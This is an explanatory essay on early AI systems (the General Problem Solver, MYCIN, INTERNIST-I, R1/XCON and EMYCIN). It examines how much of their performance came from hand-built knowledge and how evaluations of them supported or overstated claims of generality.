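# Lessons from expert systems, Watson and game engines for judging claims of AI generality

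## What does it mean to claim that an AI system is general?

The General Problem Solver was an early AI program that Allen Newell, J. C. Shaw and Herbert Simon developed from 1957 at the RAND Corporation and the Carnegie Institute of Technology. They meant it to solve problems in many subjects with a single set of methods. It worked in more than one subject, but only after people had recast each problem in a form it could use. Later programs for medical diagnosis, chess and the television quiz *Jeopardy!* also raised the question of how much else a system can do if it does one thing well. Each performed at expert level or better on some test, and people then credited it with broader competence than it had.

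In a 1957 lecture written with Newell, Simon told operations researchers (specialists in the mathematics of planning and management) that there were already "machines that think, that learn, and that create", and that in a "visible future" the range of problems they could handle would match that of the human mind. Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) reprints long passages of the lecture, and parts of it are more careful than those lines suggest. Simon warned that there were still very few successful examples, and the ones he listed were modest: a program that learned to tell the letter O from the letter A, one that found proofs in logic, one that designed small electric motors, and one that played a fair game of checkers.

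Computers of Simon's time already handled what he called well-structured problems, which people can state in numbers and solve by a known procedure. But most of what executives decide is ill-structured. Simon's example was someone drafting a sick-leave policy, who has to find the right words and has no formula for a good policy. Simon thought heuristics, rules of thumb that usually give a good answer without guaranteeing one, would let computers take on these problems too.

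### What GPS did, and what people did for it

Newell, Shaw and Simon presented GPS at a conference in Paris in June 1959, and Computers and Automation (1959) printed the paper in its July issue. GPS works on any problem that someone can describe in terms of objects and operators. An object might be a chess position or a logic formula. An operator turns one object into another, as a legal move turns one chess position into the next. The main heuristic is means-ends analysis. GPS compares the current object with the desired one, picks out the most important difference, finds an operator that affects that kind of difference, applies it, and compares again. If the operator can't be applied to the current object, GPS sets a subgoal of changing the object so that it can.

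The paper gives the example of a parent who wants to take his son to nursery school. The difference between the current situation and the goal is distance, a car changes distance, the car needs a battery, a repair shop has batteries, and so on. The paper presents this as some reason to hope that GPS might manage the common-sense thinking of daily life. But the example is easy to follow because the reader already has knowledge of cars, batteries and shops that GPS lacked.

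One of their logic problems is small enough to follow in full. The task is to turn R·(¬P ⊃ Q) into (Q ∨ P)·R, or in words, to get from "R, and if not P then Q" to "Q or P, and R". The two formulas have the same meaning, and the puzzle is to get from one to the other by permitted steps. Before the program started, people supplied:

- a notation for formulas
- twelve rules for rewriting them, such as swapping the two sides of an "and", or replacing "if A then B" with "not A, or B"
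- six kinds of difference between formulas, including the order of the parts and the connective that joins them ("and", "or", "if … then")
- a table of which rules affect which differences
- a ranking of the differences from most to least important.

GPS then compared the two formulas and found a difference in order, since R is on the left in one and on the right in the other. The table listed the swapping rule for that difference, so GPS applied it and got (¬P ⊃ Q)·R. The next comparison found a difference in connective, since the new formula had "if … then" where the target had "or". The first rule listed for that difference did not fit, and making it fit would have required removing that same difference, so GPS tried another. That rule turned "if not P then Q" into "P or Q". One more swap gave "Q or P", and the formulas matched. The run took 16 goals and subgoals.

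This is real problem-solving, because nobody gave GPS the sequence of steps and it backed out of a dead end without help. It is also a search through a small space that people had already laid out, labelled and ranked. Newell, Shaw and Simon thought that a program could easily work out the table of connections by comparing the two sides of each rule. In this example people chose the six differences, which seems the larger contribution.

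The same methods also proved a trigonometric identity, (tan x + cot x) sin x cos x = 1, in 33 goals, after the authors replaced the rules of logic with rules of algebra and trigonometry. They called the program "general" because its heuristics were separate from the subject matter, so the same ones could serve for different subjects. The name accurately described how they had organised the program, but it can easily be mistaken for a description of what the program could do.

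Newell (1963), in *A Guide to the General Problem-Solver Program GPS-2-2*, acknowledged both readings. He wrote that the name expressed an "aspiration" to handle a wide range of tasks, and also the fact that the program's organisation was in many respects independent of the task. The guide also allows a rough estimate of how much people had to supply for each subject. The version it documents had two completed subjects, logic and the missionaries and cannibals puzzle, in which three of each must cross a river in a two-person boat without the cannibals ever outnumbering the missionaries on either bank. The general core filled about 4,700 words of computer memory. Logic needed another 2,100 words and the river puzzle 900, so subject-specific material made up about 31% of the problem-solver for logic and 16% for the puzzle. For the puzzle, people had to write a special routine for the crossings,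 which did not fit the format they had used for logic. Newell's instructions for adding another subject have about twenty headings.

Even these figures leave out the work of deciding how to describe the puzzle. If each of the six travellers is named, there are 2⁷ = 128 ways to distribute them and the boat between two banks, but if only the numbers of missionaries and cannibals on each bank matter, there are 4 × 4 × 2 = 32. The puzzle is the same, but a person has cut the search space to a quarter of its size by describing it differently. Amarel studied this relation between formulation and efficiency in *On Representations of Problems of Reasoning about Actions*, and thought that researchers would have to understand it before they could design programs that choose a good formulation for themselves.

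In a 1976 essay quoted in C2 Wiki's *General Problem Solver*, the computer scientist Drew McDermott complained that the program's name had caused "needless excitement and distraction". He proposed "Local-Feature-Guided Network Searcher" instead, which is less flattering but, going by the logic example, accurate.

A part of a system is hand-built if people wrote or tuned it for one task, rather than the system learning it from data or experience. The logic rules and the table of connections were hand-built. People also wrote the core of GPS, but not for any one task, so it does not count as hand-built. Generality is the ability to do well on many kinds of task, including kinds that the builders did not prepare for. GPS had a little ability across different kinds of task, but almost none on kinds its builders had not prepared for.

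An overclaim is a statement about what a system can do that goes beyond what its tests support. It is judged against the evidence available at the time, so it differs from a failed forecast. In 1957, Simon predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. It took forty, so the forecast was poor. The overclaim was that people could already program any large, fast computer to show intuition, insight and learning. A few programs for letters, logic and checkers could not support that. GPS did not support it two years later either, because its problems were supplied with objects, operators and a ranked list of differences, which provide most of the structure that a sick-leave policy lacks.

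### A score, a field, many fields

Someone who says that a system "can do" medicine, chess or language may be making any of several claims, which need different evidence.

The most modest claim is that the system got a certain score on a certain test. Supporting it requires a record of which cases the test contained, who picked them, how the graders judged the answers, and under what conditions the system and any human rivals worked. With that record, the claim is about as safe as claims about AI get, but it doesn't yet imply anything about how the system would do on cases outside the test.

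Competence in the field a test comes from is a bigger claim than a good score on the test. It means that the system would do about as well on the cases that arise in practice, in the proportions in which they arise, including those with half the information missing. The test cases therefore have to resemble that mixture, and someone other than the builders should choose them. It also matters what the system does with a case it cannot handle. In *Some Expert Systems Need Common Sense*, McCarthy (1984) reported that MYCIN, a program that advised doctors on blood infections and meningitis, scored on a par with specialists when used as intended. Yet some of the experts he asked thought it nowhere near usable outside experiments, because it could not detect when a case was beyond its limits. Both judgments can be correct, because a good score does not show that a system is ready for practical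 use.

Senator (2026), in *Implications for AI Research*, points out that diagnosis is a small part of what doctors do, so programs that solved it did not help them much. Competence at diagnosis, though worth having, does not amount to competence at medicine.

A test's name can lead people to infer a broader ability than the test measures. Around 2020, language systems passed the human score on a benchmark called General Language Understanding Evaluation, and headlines claimed that machines now understood language better than people. Mitchell (2021), in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, objected that such benchmarks tested only very limited versions of the abilities they were named after, and that systems could often score well by picking up statistical shortcuts in the data. Language models have improved enormously since then, but the scores at the time did not justify the claim in the headlines.

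Calling an AI system "general" usually suggests that it has ability across fields. The evidence for that claim is a set of results on different kinds of task, some of them new to the builders, together with an account of how much work people did to prepare the system for each. GPS worked on logic, trigonometry and river-crossing problems, but its reusable core needed hundreds or thousands of words of new material for every subject. Without an account of that work, GPS would look as if it had mastered all three.

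The results also have to come from one system. The linguist Bender (2026) argues that the label "artificial intelligence" makes protein folding, chess and translation look like the work of one flexible system, when each has its own purpose-built system. That is right about chess engines and protein-folding programs, but it is a much weaker objection to a current language model, which can translate, write code and discuss a medical case without anyone rebuilding it for each task. Dismissing that breadth because earlier systems lacked it would be as much a mistake as overstating it.

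These claims do not imply one another, since a system can do many tasks poorly or one task very well. *Intellectual Issues in the History of Artificial Intelligence* (Newell, 1983) describes a decade, roughly 1965 to 1975, in which the field divided over "power versus generality". Each of the early successes had shown that a machine could do one hard, well-defined task. None of those programs could handle the trivial things that people call common sense, so researchers turned to toy problems, such as how a monkey might reach some bananas, to study everyday reasoning. By the mid-1970s, the field had returned to pursuing power, this time on practical problems.

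### Where a score comes from

A high score can come from the system's own ability, its builders' preparation, or the choice of test cases. Usually all three play a part, and the score alone does not show how much each contributed.

It is fair to prepare a system for a task. A chess program needs the rules of chess, and human experts also train for years. But it is a mistake to credit the system for that preparation, because most of it does not carry over to the next task. The General Problem Solver (GPS) used its own methods of comparing, setting subgoals and backing out in both logic and trigonometry, but the twelve rules of logic it had been given did not carry over.

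The choice of test cases can matter as much, even when no one intends it to. Suppose a field of medicine contains 1,000 equally common kinds of case, and a program is right 90% of the time on the 100 kinds it has rules for and fails on the rest. Builders who draw their test from the conditions they have worked on will measure 90% accuracy, while an outsider who draws from the whole field will measure 9% for the same program.

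Demonstrations are similarly selective. In the Computers and Automation paper, Newell, Shaw and Simon said that, for lack of space, they had concentrated on the correct path to each solution, so their examples did not properly convey the amount of trial and error.

To separate the sources of a system's score, researchers can change one while holding the others fixed. They can test the choice of cases by having an outsider supply new ones from the same field. They can also combine the same hand-built material with a much cruder method. If the score stays mostly the same, most of it came from the hand-built material.

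### Three families of systems

The systems that gave rise to the best-known overclaims belong to three families:

- Expert systems, 1970s and 1980s: programs that give specialist advice by applying knowledge that people have encoded from experts. MYCIN was one, and INTERNIST-I, for internal medicine, was another.
- Game programs, from the 1950s onwards: programs that typically choose a move by searching through possible continuations and scoring the positions they reach. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997.
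- Watson, 2011: a question-answering system with which IBM beat two champions of *Jeopardy!*. IBM then sold products under the same name for other purposes, including cancer care.

Expert systems, Watson and game programs differed a good deal in how much of them people built by hand. Expert systems, as Newell described them, relied on large amounts of knowledge about one domain, sometimes with a modest amount of search. The successful chess programs of the mid-1970s relied instead on good engineering and a great deal of search, about a million positions per move. Watson learned from past quiz questions how much weight to give different kinds of evidence, although people wrote the programs that gathered the evidence. Some later game programs learned almost all their skill by playing against themselves, but they could still only play games. So hand-building cannot explain why every one of these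 systems was narrow. It explains the expert systems best, because people wrote down nearly all the knowledge in them.

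## How did expert systems produce expert answers?

An expert system has two main parts. The knowledge base stores the facts and rules that people have encoded, and the inference engine applies them to a case. Designers in the 1970s tried to keep everything about a particular subject in the knowledge base, so that the inference engine could stay much the same from one subject to another.

They came to this arrangement through experience. DENDRAL, an earlier Stanford program that analyzed chemical measurements, originally had atomic weights written into its code. According to *Knowledge Engineering*, a chapter in the MYCIN group's book about their project, someone had to edit that code whenever a test case contained an element or isotope it did not cover. The group then moved such facts into lists outside the code, so a new element needed only a new entry.

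### MYCIN: reasoning backwards from a goal

Researchers at Stanford began MYCIN in 1972 to see whether if-then rules alone could handle the reasoning in a subject as complicated as medicine. By 1984, when its builders looked back on the project in *Major Lessons from This Work*, the program had 450 rules and about 1,000 further facts in tables.

Clancey (1981) analyses one of the rules in *The Epistemology of A Rule-Based Expert System*. Rule 543 applies when the patient has meningitis, the only evidence is circumstantial, the meningitis is bacterial, and the patient is receiving corticosteroids, which are drugs that can weaken the body's defences. The rule then gives support of 0.4 to the bacterium *E. coli* as the cause, 0.2 to *Klebsiella pneumoniae* and 0.1 to *Pseudomonas aeruginosa*.

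MYCIN did not start from the patient's symptoms and see where they led. It started from a goal, looked for rules that could settle it, and treated the conditions of those rules as new goals. Programmers call this backward chaining. In Clancey's example it goes like this:

1. The goal is to find the organism behind the meningitis. Rule 543 bears on that, and MYCIN has already established its first three conditions, so the next goal is to find out whether the patient is receiving corticosteroids.
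2. By Rule 395, a patient whose immune system is not suppressed has not received corticosteroids. The next goal is to find out whether the immune system is suppressed.
3. By Rule 343, a patient who is not a "compromised host" (someone with weak defences against infection) does not have a suppressed immune system. The next goal is to find out whether the patient is a compromised host.
4. MYCIN asks the physician.

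The physician answers no. It follows that the patient's immune system is not suppressed, that the patient is not receiving steroids, and that Rule 543 does not apply. With these three goals settled, MYCIN goes on to the next rule.

A consultation usually took 50 or 60 questions. The *Annotated Typescript of a Sample MYCIN Consultation* reproduces one about a real patient at Stanford, a 34-year-old man with meningitis. His doctors did not use the program to choose his treatment. After 43 questions, MYCIN listed four bacteria that treatment should cover and recommended two antibiotics, ampicillin and gentamicin, with doses for a man of 70 kg. At any point the physician could type WHY, and MYCIN would print the rule behind the question. For instance, when WHY was typed after a question about whether the man had serious burns, MYCIN printed a rule linking burns to *Pseudomonas*.

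These explanations were useful to physicians, but they didn't give the reasons behind the rules. Clancey discovered this while building GUIDON, a program meant to teach medical students from MYCIN's knowledge base. The knowledge base did not explain why steroids make *E. coli* a more likely cause. MYCIN also couldn't explain why it looked into meningitis before checking whether the infection was bacterial. It did so because the person who wrote the rule had put the conditions in that order. The order contained part of the expert's strategy, which the program could follow but not describe.

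Even obvious knowledge had to come from people. MYCIN's builders added a rule that male patients are not pregnant, because otherwise the program could ask a series of pointless questions before it reached the clause about pregnancy. They wrote that such rules let them avoid "the appearance of stupidity".

MYCIN's builders were surprised that such a simple reasoning method was enough. The program chose from a fixed list of 120 organisms. By the builders' account, it could have applied the same rules to each organism in turn, gathering the evidence for and against it, and reached the same diagnoses, though the consultation would have been less pleasant. Most of MYCIN's skill at diagnosis was therefore in its rules.

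### Certainty factors

Medical evidence is rarely conclusive, so each MYCIN rule has a certainty factor, a number for how strongly its conditions support its conclusion. The builders asked their experts how much more strongly they would believe the conclusion once they knew that the conditions were true. If two rules support the same conclusion with strengths *a* and *b*, MYCIN combines them as

*a* + *b*(1 − *a*)

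If two rules support the same conclusion with strengths *a* and *b*, the first leaves a gap of 1 − *a* below complete certainty, and the second closes a fraction *b* of that gap. Suppose one rule supports *E. coli* at 0.6 and another at 0.5. The first leaves a gap of 0.4 and the second closes half of it, so the total is 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.8. Taking the rules in the other order gives 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.5, which is also 0.8.

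In a real case from the Stanford consultation, Rule 545, about meningitis caught in hospital, gives *E. coli* a certainty factor of 0.75. MYCIN scaled this down to 0.74 because its certainty factor for the infection being bacterial was 0.98 rather than 1. Then Rule 557, which drew on the patient's white blood cell count among other things, raised the total to 0.93. The formula implies that the second rule contributed about 0.73 on its own.

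The formula works well for a handful of independent pieces of evidence but goes wrong with many weak ones. Ten rules of strength 0.3 combine to give 0.97, and the builders warned that enough small pieces of evidence would push every hypothesis towards certainty. The formula also counts the same evidence twice if two rules rely on it. The program had no general remedy for this, so the rule writers had to look for overlaps, put related evidence into a single rule where they could, and adjust the numbers. MYCIN also ignored any conclusion with a strength below 0.2. Two rules of strength 0.1 combine to give 0.19, just under that threshold, and the rule writers sometimes chose numbers with the threshold in mind.

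The builders first tried to justify certainty factors with probability theory but later conceded that the attempt was flawed. In practice, the numbers combined how likely an organism was with how dangerous it would be to leave untreated. This seems to have done little harm. Experts needed only four or five grades of strength, and the difference between 0.7 and 0.8 hardly affected the advice.

### INTERNIST-I: diagnosis by points

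MYCIN covered a few kinds of infection. At the University of Pittsburgh, the physician Jack Myers and the computer scientist Harry Pople tried to cover all of internal medicine, and Randolph Miller joined them as a medical student. Their first program reasoned from the mechanisms of disease. They gave it up after a year because its running time grew exponentially with the number of findings in a case, and it could not reach an answer if the patient had two unrelated diseases (Miller, 2010, *A History of the INTERNIST-1 and Quick Medical Reference (QMR) Computer-Assisted Diagnosis*).

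Its replacement, INTERNIST-I, relied on a large catalogue and a scoring system. *INTERNIST-1, An Experimental Computer-Based Diagnostic Consultant for General Internal Medicine* (Miller, Pople and Myers, 1982) describes a knowledge base that took 15 person-years to build and held over 500 disease profiles and about 3,550 findings (symptoms, signs, test results and facts about the patient). A profile lists the findings that occur with a disease and gives each one two ratings. Evoking strength is how strongly the finding suggests the disease, and frequency is how often patients with the disease have the finding. Each finding also has an import rating for how important it is to explain that finding in any patient.

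INTERNIST-I turns the ratings into points:

| Rating | Evoking strength: finding present and in the profile | Frequency: finding in the profile but absent | Import: finding present but not in the profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +1 | – | – |
| 1 | +4 | −1 | −2 |
| 2 | +10 | −4 | −6 |
| 3 | +20 | −7 | −10 |
| 4 | +40 | −15 | −20 |
| 5 | +80 | −30 | −40 |

Miller and colleagues printed the full profile for alcoholic hepatitis, an inflammation of the liver, so we can score an imaginary patient by hand. The patient has jaundice (evoking strength 1, so +4), spider angiomata, or small spider-shaped blood vessels in the skin (strength 2, so +10), and Mallory bodies, or clumps of protein in liver cells (strength 3, so +20). The patient has no fever, although most people with the disease do (frequency 4, so −15). Alcoholic hepatitis also does not explain one of the patient's findings (import 3, so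 −10). The total is 4 + 10 + 20 − 15 − 10 = 9.

A score of 9 means little by itself, because INTERNIST-I uses scores only to compare diseases. Before comparing them, it separates rival diseases from those that could be present together. It treats two diseases as rivals if one explains every finding that the other explains.

Suppose a patient has jaundice, dark urine, an enlarged liver and a swollen knee. One liver disease explains the first three findings, and another explains only jaundice and dark urine. These two diseases compete because the second explains nothing that the first doesn't. A joint disease that explains only the swollen knee doesn't compete with either, because it explains a finding they don't and they explain findings it doesn't. The patient may have both a liver disease and a joint disease. This rule let the program divide up a complicated case without anyone specifying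 in advance which diseases belong together.

INTERNIST-I accepts the leading diagnosis if it scores at least 90 points more than its nearest competitor. The team chose 90 because it is slightly more than the 80 points given for a finding that occurs in only one disease. The imaginary patient's score of 9 would therefore be enough if the nearest competitor had −81, but a score of 200 would not be enough if it had 120. If the leading diagnosis has no competitor, the program accepts it immediately.

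When the lead is too small, INTERNIST-I asks for more findings, and the type of question depends on how close the race is:

- If the second-placed disease is 46 to 89 points behind, it asks about findings that would point specifically to the leader.
- If two to four diseases, counting the leader, are within 45 points of the top, it asks questions that should spread their scores apart.
- If there are five or more, it asks about findings that are common in them, hoping that some will be absent and rule diseases out.

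After reaching a diagnosis, the program sets aside every finding that the disease explains and starts again on the rest. It cannot retract a conclusion that later evidence contradicts.

The user did much of the work in a case. One published example begins with fifty findings that the patient had and fifteen that she did not, and the user had to translate all of them into INTERNIST-I's vocabulary. According to Miller, a typical case took 60 to 90 minutes.

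### R1: putting a computer together

Digital Equipment Corporation, a computer manufacturer, let its customers choose their components so freely that most of the systems it sold were one of a kind. Someone had to check that each order was complete and work out where each component went. A typical system had about 90 components, chosen from about 400 for the VAX-11/780, the first model the project covered. Digital had already failed several times to write a conventional program for the job.

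R1, which Digital later called XCON, took a purchase order, added any missing parts and drew diagrams of the layout. It was created by John McDermott of Carnegie-Mellon University, not Drew McDermott, who mocked the name of GPS. R1 worked forwards from a description of the order and the layout so far. It looked for rules whose conditions matched that description, applied one, updated the description and looked again. If two rules matched and one was a special case of the other, R1 applied the more specific one.

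John McDermott's *The Formative Years* (1981) gives one of R1's rules as an example. The rule applies only when R1 is placing modules in a box, has picked a module that connects terminals, has not yet given it any panel space, and has found a suitable slot for it. R1 then checks whether there is enough panel space.

An order took about 1,000 such steps, with an average of three options at each. A program that tried out the combinations would never finish. But McDermott found that R1 hardly had to search, because it had enough knowledge at each step to make the right choice the first time. He had expected to need rules that tested each partial layout and rejected bad ones, but R1 worked without them.

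### The work of supplying the knowledge

Knowledge engineering is the process of drawing knowledge from experts and encoding it for a program. *Knowledge Engineering* describes how this was done for MYCIN. An expert tells the engineer which rules to add or change, and the engineer makes the changes. The engineer then runs old cases to check whether the changes have broken anything, and discusses any problems with the expert. Then the expert tries new cases until the program makes a mistake, and the process repeats.

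Typing a rule into MYCIN was quick. In one example, the user enters in near-English that a certain kind of rod-shaped bacterium from the blood is probably *Bacteroides*, with a certainty of 9 out of 10. MYCIN converts the rule to its own format and prints it back for approval. Finding out what the rule should be took longer, because experts often could not state what they knew until they saw the program get a case wrong, and different experts used different concepts. The Stanford group eventually appointed a knowledge base "czar" to keep the rules consistent.

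The developers also tried to avoid the labour of writing rules, with little success. They built tools so that experts could enter rules themselves, but still needed engineers for anything complicated. They considered having a program read medical journals, but decided that simplifying the articles for it would be as much work as writing the rules.

At Pittsburgh, Myers drew on the published literature more than on his own memory, which Miller describes as photographic. A contributor spent two to four weeks of full-time work on each disease and read 50 to 250 articles about it. A finding went into the profile only if two separate groups of researchers had reported it. Senior physicians then supplied most of the evoking strengths from their own judgement. By Miller's count, the knowledge base had taken about 50 person-years, including upkeep. When Pople designed a successor that needed richer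 descriptions of each disease, Myers replied that he had already given the project ten years of work and did not have a hundred years left for it.

R1's growth is the best documented. McDermott wrote the first 250 rules in about three months, and by April 1979 the program could handle simple orders. He guessed that it had half the knowledge it needed. By September it had 750 rules, so the special cases had taken twice as many rules as the basic task. Six experts then checked its work on 50 orders and found 12 mistakes, all easy to fix. Digital began to use it in January 1980.

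Many more problems turned up in use. From May to December 1980, staff at the assembly plants filed problem reports on about 40% of orders. Some of these were false alarms or input errors, but many people at Digital had expected R1 to be getting at least 90% of orders right by then. McDermott explained that R1 was still "a very inexperienced configurer" after the test, because it had processed only a tiny fraction of the orders customers could place.

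Meanwhile, R1's job kept changing. R1 automatically added missing parts to an order, one of the main reasons for building it. But the plants preferred to assemble what they could and ask the customer about the rest, which took another 50 or so rules. Handling customers' special requirements took about 100 rules, floor plans another 100, and filling gaps exposed by the problem reports 100 more. A rewrite had cut the program to about 500 rules in the first half of 1980, but by December it was back up to 850. Digital set up a group of 12 people to maintain it.

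*Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME* (Soloway et al., 1987) reported that after seven years R1 had 6,200 rules and that about half of them changed every year, or roughly 60 a week. R1 still performed satisfactorily, but it was getting harder to change, and Digital was writing a successor in a new language designed to make maintenance easier. R1 did not learn from the orders it processed, so Digital had to pay people to make each change.

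### EMYCIN: an expert system without the expertise

MYCIN's inference engine was separate from its medical rules, so its builders could remove the rules. This left EMYCIN, a shell with an inference engine and tools for entering rules and explaining conclusions, but no knowledge of any subject. People could then add rules about another subject.

One of the programs they made this way was PUFF, which interprets tests of lung function. PUFF used the same backward chaining and form of rule as MYCIN. It was a little simpler, since it kept track only of patients, while MYCIN also had to keep track of cultures, organisms and drugs. But PUFF needed its own knowledge base, because MYCIN's rules about bacteria were no help in interpreting measurements of breathing. With other sets of rules, EMYCIN gave advice on blood clotting, complications of pregnancy, electronics, tax and the use of software.

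With an empty knowledge base, EMYCIN could not answer any questions about lungs or tax. It looked general because the same reasoning program gave specialist advice in half a dozen fields, and its builders had deliberately kept it free of assumptions about any of them. They considered the project a success in generalising MYCIN. That is fair for a reusable tool, since the shell saved programmers, including PUFF's builders, from writing a new inference engine for each subject.

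Counting code gives some idea of how much people had to supply for GPS, but for PUFF it would have missed most of the labour. The knowledge base in an EMYCIN system was small relative to the rest, so most of PUFF's code already existed. Experts and engineers needed many rounds of trial and correction to write the knowledge base, and almost everything the program could do for a doctor depended on it.

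The shell, EMYCIN, also suited only certain kinds of problem. MYCIN's builders compared it with earlier attempts at a general problem solver, and stressed that they intended its generality to be "strongly bounded". It worked for problems such as diagnosis, in which someone weighs a fixed set of data and picks answers from a list drawn up in advance. It did not suit planning or construction, so it would have been a poor fit for R1's job of assembling a layout from parts. Even choosing drugs in MYCIN did not fit, because it meant finding a combination that covered every likely organism with as few drugs and side effects as possible. The builders had to write special procedures for it.

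## What did tests of expert systems show, and what was claimed for them?

MYCIN's builders formally tested its advice three times in the 1970s. *The Problem of Evaluation*, another chapter of the MYCIN group's book, describes two tests on patients with blood infections. In the first, five Stanford specialists reviewed the program's advice on 15 cases and gave it an approval rating of just under 75%. The team then refined the rules and ran the second test with ten reviewers, half of them from other medical centres, but the rating was still about 75%.

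The builders were disappointed, because they wanted a majority of experts to approve the advice in at least 90% of cases before doctors used the program on patients. But they did not know how often experts would approve of each other's advice, so 75% might have been poor or as good as anyone could get. The reviewers also knew they were judging a computer. One complained that it had no adequate sense of how sick the patient was, and added, "You'd have to see a patient like this in order to judge."

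### MYCIN against nine human prescribers

*An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice* (Yu, Fagan and colleagues, 1979) dealt with both problems in a test on meningitis. A physician who did not know how MYCIN worked chose ten difficult cases from a county hospital's records, making sure they included viral, bacterial, fungal and tuberculous infections. The researchers gave the same written summaries to MYCIN, five Stanford faculty members, a research fellow, a resident (a doctor in training) and a medical student. Including the treatment each patient had actually received, there were ten prescriptions per case.

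Eight specialists from outside Stanford, all of whom had published on meningitis, then rated every prescription as equivalent to their own, an acceptable alternative, or unacceptable. They did not know who had written which prescription, or that one of the ten prescribers was a program. Counting the equivalent and alternative prescriptions together as acceptable, the results were:

| Prescriber | Acceptable ratings (out of 80) | Cases where most reviewers accepted the therapy (out of 10) | Cases where the therapy missed a treatable organism |
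|---|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 52 (65%) | 7 | 0 |
| Research fellow | 48 (60%) | 5 | 1 |
| Patients' own doctors | 46 (57.5%) | 7 | 0 |
| Five faculty members, on average | 44.4 (55.5%) | 4.4 | 0.4 |
| Resident | 36 (45%) | 3 | 1 |
| Medical student | 24 (30%) | 1 | 3 |

MYCIN scored highest, ahead of the best-rated faculty member, who got 62.5%. The patients' own doctors matched it on two of the three measures, but by prescribing more drugs. In eight cases they gave two or three, and in six of those, one drug or none would have been enough. In the three cases where MYCIN failed to win a majority, it had chosen penicillin alone and at least half of the reviewers preferred a combination of two drugs, so these look more like disagreements about caution than blunders.

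Ten cases are very few, though. If we treat them as a random sample of cases this hard, we can estimate how much luck might have affected MYCIN's seven majorities. Wilson's formula, a standard one for small samples, gives the 95% interval for a proportion *p* observed in *n* cases as

(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*), where *z* = 1.96

For *p* = 0.7 and *n* = 10, this comes to 0.645 ± 0.248, or about 40% to 89%. The result is therefore consistent with a program whose advice most experts would accept in anywhere from two cases out of five to almost nine out of ten. The faculty's average of 44% lies inside the interval.

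The 80 ratings are less informative than 80 independent ratings would be, because each group of eight concerns the same prescription for the same patient. MYCIN's lead over the average faculty member was 7.6 ratings, so different ratings on a single case could have eliminated it. Yu and colleagues found a statistically significant difference among the ten prescribers, but about half of the variation between their scores was due to the student's score.

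The reviewers also often disagreed with one another. Reed Letsinger, a graduate student in the MYCIN group, reanalyzed the data and found that two reviewers agreed on whether a prescription was acceptable only 59% of the time. That is not much better than chance, since two people accepting prescriptions at random at the reviewers' overall rate of 53.5% would agree about half the time (0.535² + 0.465² ≈ 0.50). This disagreement helps explain why good specialists scored in the fifties, and it supports the builders' later view that 90% had perhaps been too much to ask.

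Letsinger then scored the reviewers themselves. When a reviewer's own choice of treatment matched one of the ten prescriptions, he used the other reviewers' ratings of that prescription. Half of the reviewers scored higher than any of the ten original prescribers, including MYCIN. They may have had an advantage, since they could have looked at the ten prescriptions before writing their own. Even so, MYCIN's first place among ten prescribers does not show that it was better than the country's leading specialists.

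Yu and colleagues concluded that MYCIN compared favourably with Stanford's specialists and could be valuable to doctors with little experience of such infections. Both conclusions seem fair. They also wrote that the data demonstrated the program's "reliability", but ten cases are too few to show that, even with the several hundred less formal trials they mention. They called for further studies in a clinical setting and made no claim about MYCIN's competence in the rest of medicine.

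### INTERNIST-I and the missing diseases

INTERNIST-I covered much more of medicine than MYCIN. Miller and colleagues tested it on published exercises from Massachusetts General Hospital, in which a doctor works through a difficult past case before a pathologist gives the answer. They used cases from 1969 because they had never run that year's cases through the program, and they left the knowledge base unchanged during the test.

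INTERNIST-I, a program that works by adding up points, was tested on 19 cases with 43 major diagnoses between them. It got 25 right, 17 as firm conclusions and 8 as the leading candidate on an unresolved list. The hospital's clinicians got 28 right, and the doctors who discussed the cases got 35. The program also named 11 diseases that the patients did not have, slightly fewer than the 13 named by each group of doctors.

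But Miller and colleagues had started with 42 cases. Before running any of them, they read the final diagnoses and rejected every case with a major diagnosis missing from the knowledge base. They thought such a case would not be a fair test, because the program could not name the disease.

That is a reasonable way to test how well the program reasons about diseases in its knowledge base. A hospital considering it would also need to know its coverage, the share of real cases the program has the knowledge to handle. On this sample, coverage was 19 out of 42, or 45%.

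This was lower than the size of the knowledge base might suggest. Miller and colleagues estimated that it held 70 to 75% of the major diagnoses in internal medicine. If a case has three major diagnoses, each with a 75% chance of being in the knowledge base, all three are there in only 42% of cases (0.75³). At 70%, it would be 34%.

We can also estimate how INTERNIST-I would have scored if the test had included diseases missing from its knowledge base. It got 58% of the diagnoses right in the cases it was given, and the clinicians got 65%. According to Miller and colleagues, the excluded diagnoses were neither rarer nor more complex than the others, so the clinicians would probably have done about as well on them. INTERNIST-I would have got 58% of the diagnoses in its knowledge base and none of the rest, which makes 41 to 44% overall and widens its gap with the clinicians from 7 percentage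 points to more than 20. Even that score may be too high, because the program would also have had to cope with symptoms of diseases it had no profile for.

The program's most common fault on the 19 cases, with six instances, was attributing a finding to the wrong cause. In one case, it attributed the patient's low potassium to a brain disorder brought on by liver disease. Low potassium helps to cause that disorder, so the program should have looked for a separate explanation. In another case, it could not tell whether a mass was pressing on the stomach from the liver or the pancreas, and it diagnosed liver cancer instead of pancreatitis.

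Miller and colleagues thought that INTERNIST-I had done remarkably well given its simple methods, but they said it was not reliable enough for clinical use.

By the 1990s, doctors could buy programs of this kind. *Performance of four computer-based diagnostic systems* (Berner, Webster and colleagues, 1994) tested four of them, including QMR, which had grown out of INTERNIST-I. Ten expert clinicians summarized 105 difficult cases from real patients. The programs' share of correct diagnoses ranged from 52% to 71%. On average, the programs suggested fewer than half of the diagnoses the experts had listed as reasonable, but each also suggested about two more per case that the experts found relevant and had not thought of.

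Berner and colleagues recommended the programs for physicians who could pick out the useful suggestions and ignore the irrelevant ones. Such physicians might well benefit from a longer list of possibilities. Because the programs relied on the user's judgment, they could support a competent doctor much better than they could replace one.

### A patient with cholera

Every patient in the blinded test of MYCIN had infectious meningitis. According to McCarthy, if a user instead tells the program that a patient has cholera bacteria in the intestines, it recommends only two weeks of tetracycline, an antibiotic. This would presumably kill the bacteria, but the patient would most likely die long before the two weeks were up. Cholera kills mainly through fluid loss, so the urgent treatment is to replace the fluid.

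McCarthy explained the failure by listing what the program could represent: bacteria, symptoms, tests, sites of infection, antibiotics and treatments. It had no concept of a doctor, a hospital, illness, life or death, even though its advice was meant to keep people alive. It asked many questions about the patient but had no way to compare one patient with another, so it would have been hard to modify it to learn from experience.

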